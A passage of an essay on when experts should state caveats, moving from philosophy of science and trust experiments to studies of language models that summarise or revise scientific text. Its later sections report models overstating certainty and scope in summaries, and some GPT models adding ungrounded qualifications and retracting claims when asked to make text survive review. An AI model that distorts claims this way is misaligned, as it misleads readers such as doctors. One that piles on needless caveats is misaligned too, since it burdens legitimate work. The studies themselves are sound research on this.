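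Publishing the reasons behind a conclusion avoids some of these problems, because it draws attention to the disputed premise rather than to the people who dispute it. In the screening example, publishing the three vote counts would be enough. Real committees have more premises, and members may not agree on what those are. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. Ann, for example, might conclude from trials of screening as a whole that it does no good, and infer that early treatment doesn't work. Requiring an agreed list of reasons could therefore prevent a committee from giving advice that all its members support for different reasons. Reasons also take up space, and the sea-level table shows that readers may drop even a caveat in the heading.

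These objections apply mostly to long or unfocused dissent. A useful minority statement could be two sentences long, giving the number of members who disagree, the premise they reject and the evidence that would change their minds. Readers could then tell whether one member disagreed or the committee was split. When the whole committee agrees on the advice but not on the reasons, a short note saying so would be more honest than an invented common argument.

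If the dispute is about a quantity, the committee can also publish a number for the part it can't agree on. In 2021, for example, the climate panel projected a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 meters could not be ruled out because the behavior of the ice sheets was so uncertain. Journalists can still quote the likely range alone, but engineers who read the summary also have a figure for a more extreme rise.

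## The case for leaving caveats out

Most people who hear that the sea is rising have no decision that depends on the climate panel's most extreme figure, and a shorter statement is quicker to read and easier to remember. The case for short, confident summaries can be put as follows:

1. Most readers can't check a field's reasoning, because nobody has the time or training to check more than a little of what they rely on.
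2. They will be right more often if they accept the field's conclusion than if they weigh the caveats themselves.
3. Every caveat takes up attention, and details that make no difference can hide the ones that do.
4. Readers often misunderstand stated doubts, and people with something to gain exploit them.
5. A writer should therefore leave out any caveat that would not change what the reader does.

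The conclusion is close to the test for an adequate summary, which also allows a writer to omit anything that would not change the reader's answer. It is less clear that writers can tell which caveats would not change it, or that the four premises support the conclusion.

### Relying on other people's knowledge

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has long defended a division of intellectual labor, in which people investigate different questions and rely on one another's answers. In *Knowledge, Democracy, and the Internet*, Mößner and Kitcher (2017) concluded that the internet could not end this division by making everyone equally authoritative. Residents know a place's layout better than people on another continent, and someone with unusual stomach pains will usually do better to ask a doctor than a stranger. Scientists depend on others in the same way for questions outside their own specialty.

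Readers may not even need to follow the reasoning. On OUPblog, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken argues that laypeople who understand little of the evidence can still rationally accept what scientists tell them, if they appreciate that science is the most reliable source on the question. He calls this "appreciative deference".

It is hard to improve on a field's consensus by studying the caveats. Suppose that 90 of a field's 100 conclusions are right. A reader studies the caveats and rejects the conclusions that look weak, which turn out to be half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones. The reader has rejected 5 wrong conclusions and 18 right ones, and is right about 77 questions instead of 90. To gain anything, the reader would have to reject wrong conclusions at more than nine times the rate of right ones, and few outsiders could do that.

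But readers use caveats both to decide whether the experts are right and to find out whether a conclusion applies to their own case. The second use often takes no special training. Any doctor can see that a study of hospital patients doesn't cover a patient at home.

The calculation also assumes that the reader has found a reliable field. Mößner and Kitcher point out that people choose their sources by "markers", such as a well-known hospital's name on a website, and that these can lead them to unreliable ones. Doctors who trusted Porter and Jick's letter because of the journal it appeared in were using a marker that is usually reliable.

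### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks what else might explain why experts agree. They might have been lucky. They might share a bias, or have misleading evidence. They might also have decided to present a united front. Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree:

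- **Social calibration:** the experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller's counterexample is the document from a 1994 United Nations population conference, where delegates could accept terms such as "reproductive rights" because each side read them differently.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
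- **Social diversity:** the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

Miller defends the last condition with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. You then learn that tobacco companies helped pay for all of this research. The evidence is as varied as before, but the money is now a better explanation of the agreement.

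Several unrelated pressures can also push a field toward the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused them in 1954, and the theory's supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little interest in a cure that would end the need for antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus.

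Miller does not require unanimity for consensus. If each of 100 researchers independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6 percent, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97 percent. So we should expect a few dissenters even when a claim is well supported, and a writer can often leave them out. Miller's example of such dissenters is the handful of scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS.

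The conditions also weaken the defense. To judge whether to accept a conclusion without its reasons, readers need to know whether the evidence comes from independent sources, who paid for it and how many experts disagree. These are caveats too, and a writer who cuts them along with the technical ones removes the information that would justify relying on the experts. Keeping them can be brief and useful to a layperson, as in "Several independent methods agree, and public and private laboratories have confirmed the result."

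### Details that get in the way

The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists often *ought* to leave details out, because too much information hides the patterns they want to understand. One of her examples is the ideal gas law. For one mole of gas with pressure p, volume V and temperature T, it is

pV = RT

where R is a constant. The law ignores the forces between molecules, so it is never exactly true. Physicists can correct it with as many terms as they like:

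pV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

where B, C and D depend on the gas and its temperature. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the corrections change the result by about half a percent. They are no help to someone who wants to know why a balloon expands in the sun, and that person may wonder why anyone mentioned them. Elgin cites the philosopher Paul Grice's advice not to give more information than the purpose requires, since listeners assume that whatever they hear is relevant. A list of twenty limitations can mislead in the same way if only one of them matters.

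Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, adds that researchers keep using simplified explanations when more accurate ones are available. Biologists can explain cooperation with a model that ignores how animals inherit the trait, and the same model works for bacteria and governments. Adding the genetics would improve the model for one species but make it useless for the others. Other philosophers reply that only the true parts of such a model explain anything, and that the false parts only make it easier to use. This disagreement matters little to someone writing a summary, because both sides accept that simplification helps and that the result must be accurate enough.

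Elgin's argument supports the use of scientific models better than it supports stating conclusions without their caveats. She accepts that a simplification can help with one purpose and mislead for another, as the pendulum formula would mislead a clockmaker. She also says that people have to know a model's assumptions to use it correctly. At fifty times atmospheric pressure, the ideal gas law overstates the volume of carbon dioxide by more than a third. Chemists know not to use it there, but a doctor who reads that "addiction is rare" isn't told when that claim doesn't apply.

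Detail also takes up readers' time. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) write the total effort of communicating an idea as a + bN, where a is the author's one-time effort to explain it, b is each reader's effort to understand it, and N is the number of readers. "Research debt" is their name for what builds up when authors put too little effort into explaining. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total.

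A caveat that takes five seconds to read takes 100,000 readers about 139 hours in total. If it changes nobody's decision, that time is wasted. If one reader in a thousand would act differently, it changes 100 decisions, or one for about every 83 minutes of reading. That is time well spent when the decision is whether to prescribe an opioid. Saving time is therefore a good reason to cut long lists of minor limitations, but not the word "hospitalized".

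Olah and Carter wanted authors to rework an idea until it was easier to grasp, which they thought could take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. They weren't recommending that authors drop caveats, which takes neither effort nor understanding.

### Opinions that scientists keep out of print

Scientists already omit one kind of caveat from their papers on purpose. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that modern science depends on a rule that scientists may appeal only to empirical evidence in journals. They may privately find a theory beautiful or absurd, and this may affect which experiments they run and how they interpret the results, but they don't print it. Strevens considers the rule irrational in one sense, because it excludes some relevant considerations. It works because scientists who can't win an argument by calling a theory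 implausible have to collect evidence instead.

Strevens discusses the eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds, and a calculation from Newton's theory gave half as much. Two telescopes produced results near Einstein's figure and a third produced one near Newton's, which the astronomers discounted because that telescope's focus had changed. Their report included all three results and the focus problem, but not how plausible Arthur Eddington, one of the expedition's leaders, had found Einstein's theory beforehand.

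When a paper reports a result without its authors' final confidence in the claim, readers with different opinions can use the same evidence. Suppose a result is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A reader who thought the claim had a 50 percent chance of being true should now be 91 percent sure of it, while one who gave it a 1 percent chance should be only 9 percent sure. If five papers reported only their authors' final confidence, someone who combined the figures could count the same prior opinions five times.

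An outsider may not know which starting figure is reasonable. Specialists can read a striking paper and remain almost certain that its claim is false without any of them saying so in print. A later reader from another field may then take the paper at face value, and will find the specialists' doubts as hard to recover as the laser builders' unwritten knowledge was.

So Strevens gives a reason to keep opinions about plausibility out of reports of evidence, but not out of summaries. Readers who rely on a summary because they can't judge the evidence themselves especially need to know how experts judge it. The climate panel publishes such judgments when it states its confidence in a finding.

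### Doubt as a product

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how tobacco companies, and later opponents of environmental regulation, kept questions open in public after researchers had largely settled them. "Doubt is our product," an executive of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. The companies could point to real gaps in the evidence, such as exactly how smoke causes cancer, and present them as a reason to wait, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe.

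This can leave the public unsure whether experts agree at all. In a 2011 talk described in Scientific American's *Dividing cognitive labor, sharing a world* (2011), Kitcher cited figures showing that about two-fifths of Americans believed that most scientists thought global warming was happening, while nearly as many believed that scientists disagreed a lot about it. People who believe scientists disagree a lot can't easily tell an honest caveat from a manufactured dispute.

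But leaving caveats out of summaries is a weak defense against people who can read the journals, because they can still find the caveats and then accuse the experts of hiding them. Companies also exploit missing caveats when certainty helps their sales more than doubt does. Purdue Pharma, for example, used Porter and Jick's finding without its restrictions to sell OxyContin.

It would be safer to say what the doubt does not affect, as in "Researchers are still working out how smoke causes cancer, but they agree that it does." Anyone who quotes only the first half has to cut the sentence, which others can easily point out.

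### What candor costs

Experts may also fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

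| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered both kinds of trust, while the range made no significant difference to either. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly changed trust in the source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website each saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range to the headline figure did not significantly change their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

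Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since an uncertain number deserves less trust than an exact one. Stating the uncertainty did not significantly raise trust in any of the experiments. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range lowers trust less because it is precise. But when the range was halved or doubled, people thought the number was about equally uncertain. They had noticed the caveat but made little use of the range's size, which somewhat supports leaving the caveat out.

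Later studies have mostly found that communicating uncertainty has small effects on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics. Showing a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect.

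An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects in different groups. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that people would lose trust when told that evidence they agreed with was uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues had looked for a similar effect with immigration figures and found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

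The effect of a caveat also depends on its kind. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (0.12). *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. They rated scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists acknowledged their own study's limitations.

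The evidence is strongest for numerical ranges, but most of the caveats in this history were of other kinds. According to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, little is known about what happens when experts admit that the evidence itself is poor. Van der Bles and colleagues also measured trust just after people read the text, so their results can't show what happens when readers later discover an omission. In *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, Van der Bles told the Nuffield Foundation that reporting uncertain estimates as absolute could cause resentment "if people end up feeling misled".

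### Who chooses, and what readers can still reach

Even if stated doubts do some harm, a writer must know what readers will do with the summary to apply the rule about omission. In 1980, nobody could have listed every later use of Porter and Jick's letter. Readers facing the same decision may also accept different risks. Kitcher wants the public to defer to scientists where appropriate but holds that nobody is an expert on value judgments, according to a review of his 2011 book *Science in a Democratic Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A climate scientist can estimate the chance of a 2-meter rise in sea level but has no special authority on how much risk a coastal town should accept. Whether the town needs the caveat depends on both the chance of the rise and the risk the town should accept.

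Experts who choose for the public may also have their own interests. Miller describes a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty, but they also worried that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists seemed divided. Douglas (2021), in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, argues that people need to understand science as a continuing process of criticism rather than a store of facts. Readers who have only seen experts agree may take an ordinary correction as proof of incompetence or dishonesty.

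Defenders of omission can fairly reply that the writer has to make the first selection of caveats. Readers can't ask for a caveat they have never heard of, and if a writer includes every conceivable warning, even groundless ones, as AI models sometimes do, readers can't tell which ones matter. The two sides disagree about whether the writer's selection should be final. Readers who can reach the rest of the reasoning may lose only a few minutes to a writer's wrong guess, but without that access they can't correct it.

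Publishing the full record is not always enough because, as Mößner and Kitcher note, people may find the right source and still be unable to extract what they need from it. In his 2011 talk, Kitcher proposed that climate scientists take representative groups of citizens behind the scenes and show them the evidence and the sources of climate denial. If this worked, other people could rely on fellow citizens who had looked at the reasoning. The Scientific American article welcomed the aim but asked who would pay, and predicted that opponents would call the project political lobbying.

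Readers also need some sign that there is more to look for. The papers that misused Porter and Jick's letter cited it, but a doctor who read in one of them that addiction was rare had no reason to look up the letter.

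## How language models change certainty and scope when they summarise

A doctor who wants to know whether a drug is addictive can now ask a chatbot instead of searching the journals. Chatbots run on language models, programs that write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. A model can summarize a paper in seconds. Like a human author, it may drop caveats, but its mistakes are easier to study because researchers can give a dozen models the same paragraph, change a few words of the request, and compare the claims in the summaries.

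### Broader claims in summaries

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries from ten models made broader claims than the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. A text counted as making a broad claim if it stated a result as a generic claim, reported it in the present tense, or recommended an action. Two people classified the texts. Peters and Chin-Yee report that a third person, who classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, mostly agreed with them.

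One study concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary leaves out the weekly dosing, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and adds a safety claim that was not in the conclusion.

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts made a broad claim. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 percent did.

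| Model | Simple request | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The second request was not to introduce any inaccuracies, and it made broad claims more common for every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. More ordinary explanations are possible. The request didn't mention scope, and it may have produced longer summaries, with more sentences that could count as broad. Comparing the lengths of the summaries would test this.

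Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by three models as in the experts' summaries. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which a reader could easily take to mean that five times as many summaries made broad claims. If half of the experts' summaries made a broad claim, this odds ratio would mean that 83 percent of the models' summaries did. That is still a large difference, although the experts may have been more careful than a typical press officer.

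Newer models have superseded all ten, so these percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now. Peters and Chin-Yee warned that newer models tended to be worse, but their results were mixed. With the simple request, the share of broad claims rose from 34 to 50 to 65 percent across three successive OpenAI models, then fell to 41 percent for ChatGPT-4.5. The study also judged summaries against the original text, so any broader claim counted against a model, even one the evidence supported.

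### Measuring a change in certainty

Like human authors, models can broaden a claim and still sound cautious. In one study, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots. This summary added a hedge but omitted the 90-day period, so certainty needs to be measured separately from scope.

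Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty distortion in sentences that models had reworded. If c(x) is the certainty that the original sentence x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is the model's version, the change in certainty is

δ = c(y) − c(x)

The distortion rate is the share of sentences for which δ is not zero. Scoring the certainty of a single sentence is hard, so Belem and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the sentences in each pair. It judged which one expressed the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and if it picked a different sentence each time, the pair counted as unchanged.

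To validate GPT-5.4 mini as a judge, 129 people rated a sample of 240 pairs in the same way. They agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater, but human raters often disagree about whether a sentence has become more certain.

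Five models reworded 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The table gives the distortion rates.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, rewritten as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
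| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Many of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which one sentence was "clearly" more certain, the rates for news fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent. The 75 percent figure is therefore a fair count of detectable changes but a poor guide to how often they would seriously mislead a reader.

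Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For scientific findings, three of the five made 1.5 to 2 times as many increases as decreases, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama made about as many of each. For the X-ray sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. When paraphrasing a claim that happiness after having a child "may be strongest" the first time, Gemini wrote that it "is strongest". Where researchers concluded that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat, Claude wrote that they had "significantly reduced" it.

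A model may drop hedges just to shorten a sentence. Shorter versions were more likely to sound more certain. But several models also raised certainty in about half of the news versions that were within one word of the original length, so shortening is only part of the explanation.

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three companies. In news rewriting, the distortion rate was lower for Claude Opus 4.7 (55.7 percent) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (74.8 percent), but GPT-5.4 nano (44.3 percent) and the full GPT-5.4 (46.1 percent) had about the same rate.

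GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 23 percent of the findings and lowered it in 21 percent. The full GPT-5.4 raised it in 15 percent and lowered it in 31 percent, although models are reported to tend to exaggerate certainty. With X-ray sentences, however, the full GPT-5.4 mostly raised certainty, so the direction depends on the task as well as the model.

### Five rounds of paraphrase

People often work from text that a model has already reworded. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output for five rounds, and compared every version with the original.

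Nearly all of the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but certainty kept rising in X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20 percent of the X-ray sentences after one round and in 40 percent after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed almost flat. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks small, but a doctor might treat the last version as a diagnosis.

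The first round raised certainty in 20 percent of sentences, but each later round did so in only about 7 percent, on average, of the sentences that were still unaffected. The total after five rounds was 40 percent. It would have been 67 percent if every round had continued at the first round's rate.

The two kinds of text may differ because X-ray reports contain more hedges to lose. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 words or phrases expressing uncertainty per 100 words in the X-ray texts and 1.54 in the scientific findings. A radiologist's "could possibly represent" can lose its hedges one at a time, while a sentence with a single "may" has only one to lose. Belem and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by comparing scientific and X-ray sentences with the same number of hedges.

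### Whole abstracts and reports

Summaries usually cover a whole document, so Belem and colleagues also gave the five models 500 full abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims in the abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. They changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in the X-ray reports.

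These results are less reliable than those for single sentences. The judge had to find the matching claim in each text, and no independent human raters checked its matches. For X-ray reports, the researchers tested the judge on 160 pairs they had written to show an increase, a decrease or no change in certainty, but they also used those pairs to improve its instructions. They ran no such test for abstracts. The strongest evidence of a shift toward certainty comes from abstracts, which are the task most like ordinary summarizing but also the one where the measurement was tested least.

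### Does a lower temperature help?

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable word, and at higher settings it sometimes chooses others. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent compared with their usual setting of 1, mostly by making sentences more certain.

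The studies used different models and tasks, and one measured scope while the other measured certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee generated only 400 of their summaries at temperature 0. But both results could also be right, because temperature 0 exaggerates whatever a model already tends to do. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 60 percent chance of writing "is" at some point in a sentence and a 40 percent chance of writing "may be". At temperature 0 it will write "is" every time. If the chances were reversed, it would write "may be" every time.

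If this is correct, temperature 0 should help when a model makes a mistake less than half the time and hurt when it makes the mistake more than half the time. Llama's results fit this explanation, since it had the highest distortion rate for paraphrased findings and also got worse the most. A proper test would run the same models on the same texts at both settings and measure scope and certainty together.

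A third study is closer to Belem and colleagues' result. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models choose phrases such as "very likely" to describe numerical predictions. Higher temperatures made the choices follow the numbers slightly better, but also made them much less consistent. Getting the same wording every time is therefore not a sign that the wording is right.

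### Asking a model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues found that a general request for accuracy, telling models to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything, reduced distortion in both directions, whereas such requests had backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee. Adding an explicit instruction not to change the certainty lowered the rate of distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news.

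With that instruction, the models raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, and the average change was close to zero. But about four sentences in ten still expressed the wrong amount of certainty. A researcher who surveys thousands of summaries might therefore see no bias, even though someone who reads only one has little protection from these errors. Belem and colleagues suggest having software compare each version with its source and reject those that differ, but they did not test this.

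### Requests that make models too cautious

A different request can make models too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked eight of OpenAI's GPT models and four models from other companies to revise each paragraph "so that it holds up under peer review". The models received only the paragraph and a phrase indicating where in the paper it came from.

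Another model then looked for ungrounded qualifications, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that", worries about problems the source never mentioned, and vague restrictions to "the evaluated settings". When Liao and colleagues planted sentences to test the model, it caught 97 percent of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the claims and genuine limitations. It also recorded whether each of the authors' claims had been softened or retracted, though it was less reliable at spotting retractions.

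| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words of results analysis | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

GPT-6-astra, the newest GPT model in the study, added at least one ungrounded qualification to almost every paragraph of results analysis. It also added such qualifications when writing from a list of a paper's methods and results, although that request did not mention review and the list included the unfavorable results.

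When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, all 12 models added about as few ungrounded qualifications as the authors had. This doesn't contradict Belem and colleagues, because changing "may be" to "is" adds no qualification and so would not be counted.

The wording of the request greatly affected how many qualifications the models added. Asking a model to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise produced the most, while asking it to maximize the chance of acceptance produced far fewer. Asking for accuracy also produced qualifications. GPT-6-astra added about 80 percent as many when asked to make the paragraph "scientifically accurate" as when asked to make it hold up under review. For most of the older models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking for accuracy had made claims broader. But Peters and Chin-Yee had asked for a summary without mistakes, whereas Liao and colleagues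 asked for a revision, which encourages the model to look for mistakes in the original.

In another test, each model wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, three recent GPT models retracted between 11 and 25 percent of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Three rounds of polishing, by contrast, left the number of qualifications close to that in the original.

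### Was the caution justified?

Many authors had claimed too much. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged what GPT-6-astra had done to 58 claims when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. They agreed that it had retracted 18. Both thought 13 of these retractions were justified and one was unnecessary, and they disagreed or were unsure about the other four. The students never agreed that a paper supported a retracted claim.

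The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60, most of them written by GPT-6-astra, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were justified and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

Some of the unnecessary changes may have happened because the model was not given the rest of the paper. One paragraph included the claim that the journal *eLife*'s plain-language summaries simplify research more than other summaries do. GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". This was a reasonable objection to the paragraph, but readability measurements elsewhere in the paper confirmed the claim. Giving the model the whole paper might prevent such mistakes, though Liao and colleagues did not test this.

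### How AI reviewers respond

Liao and colleagues also had two AI models review the paragraphs. Both gave higher scores to versions written to address a reviewer's concerns than to polished ones. Removing only the ungrounded qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.82 points out of 10. Part of the drop may come from other content lost in the cutting, since the score fell further when more words were removed. Four PhD students who read GPT-6-astra's versions found the more heavily qualified ones harder to read and thought the writers sounded less certain.

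*Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. A model rewrote 504 conference submissions in both a confident and a tentative style while keeping the scientific content the same. All six AI reviewers preferred the confident style. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of the papers and the tentative version higher for 6 percent. Adding hedges to confident versions lowered the scores given by all three models tested.

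Macharla Vasu and colleagues mainly added and removed words such as "may" and "appears", while Liao and colleagues mostly removed qualifications about what the results did not show. AI reviewers may reward an author who firmly states a narrow claim and penalize one who sounds unsure of it. If so, authors who revise their papers to please AI reviewers will add disclaimers and remove hedges, even those that reflect real doubt about the evidence.

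### Why models make these changes

Models may change the certainty of findings partly because they imitate the kind of writing they are asked for. Journalists often write "scientists have discovered", and so did Claude and Gemini when asked for news. But by the same measure, journalists changed the certainty of only 23.9 percent of the same findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the models. The journalists may have had more information and different aims, so the comparison is rough. Imitating journalism also can't explain why models change certainty in a plain paraphrase.

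Another possible cause is preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they rate highly. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite a study of question answering in which models became more likely to use confident wording after such training, but nobody has shown that this training causes distortion when models rewrite text. Peters and Chin-Yee saw some support for this explanation in ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a preview and made fewer broad claims than ChatGPT-4o. But that is one model, and it may have differed from ChatGPT-4o in many other ways.

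A general preference for confidence also cannot explain why recent GPT models add so many disclaimers. Developers may have started to reward caution, perhaps by using AI graders that score cautious answers higher, but Liao and colleagues could not tell which part of training was responsible.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models make a claim sound more certain when they agree with it. They asked each model for its view of the scientific findings and found almost no relationship between that view and how the model had changed the certainty of the claims.

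The evidence is strongest for the wording of the request, because Liao and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the model and the paragraph the same. The wording largely determines whether GPT-6-astra adds qualifications. It does not explain why GPT-6-astra adds so many more than Claude Opus 5.5 given the same request. That difference must come from how the companies built and trained the models.

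### Checking claims in a separate step

A model can make both kinds of mistake in one answer. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, all taken from newly accepted papers and so probably unanswered until then. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly described 98 percent as unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it plainly described only 8 percent that way, and usually hedged by saying that related work had already answered most of the question.

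In the same answers, models exaggerated what the related papers had shown. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

Zyskind then used a fixed template to build new answers from each model's yes-or-no verdict and its separate checks. GPT-6-Astra's share of plain statements rose from 8 to 95 percent. Telling models to state their verdict first helped much less. When they worked from the same papers, the average for all six rose only from 52 to 63 percent, because the models made the verdict unclear in the sentences that followed. A separate check may work better than an instruction to be careful, though Zyskind tested it on judgments of novelty and not on summaries.

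### What to look for

A model's summary, paraphrase or news version of a text is more likely to make claims too broad or too certain than too narrow or too cautious, so readers should compare its conclusion with the original for missing hedges, populations and time limits. Some large models may err in the opposite direction when writing news, as the full GPT-5.4 did. Recent GPT models are likely to add too many qualifications when asked to check or defend a text, so users should check what evidence supports each one. If the model retracts a claim, that deserves more attention, since the claim may really have been overstated.

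Making both requests in turn may not cancel the errors. A model asked to check the sentence "addiction is rare in patients treated with narcotics" might add that "these results do not establish the risk in all settings". That sounds properly cautious, but a doctor reading it still wouldn't learn that the patients were in the hospital.

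## Literature reviews written by AI

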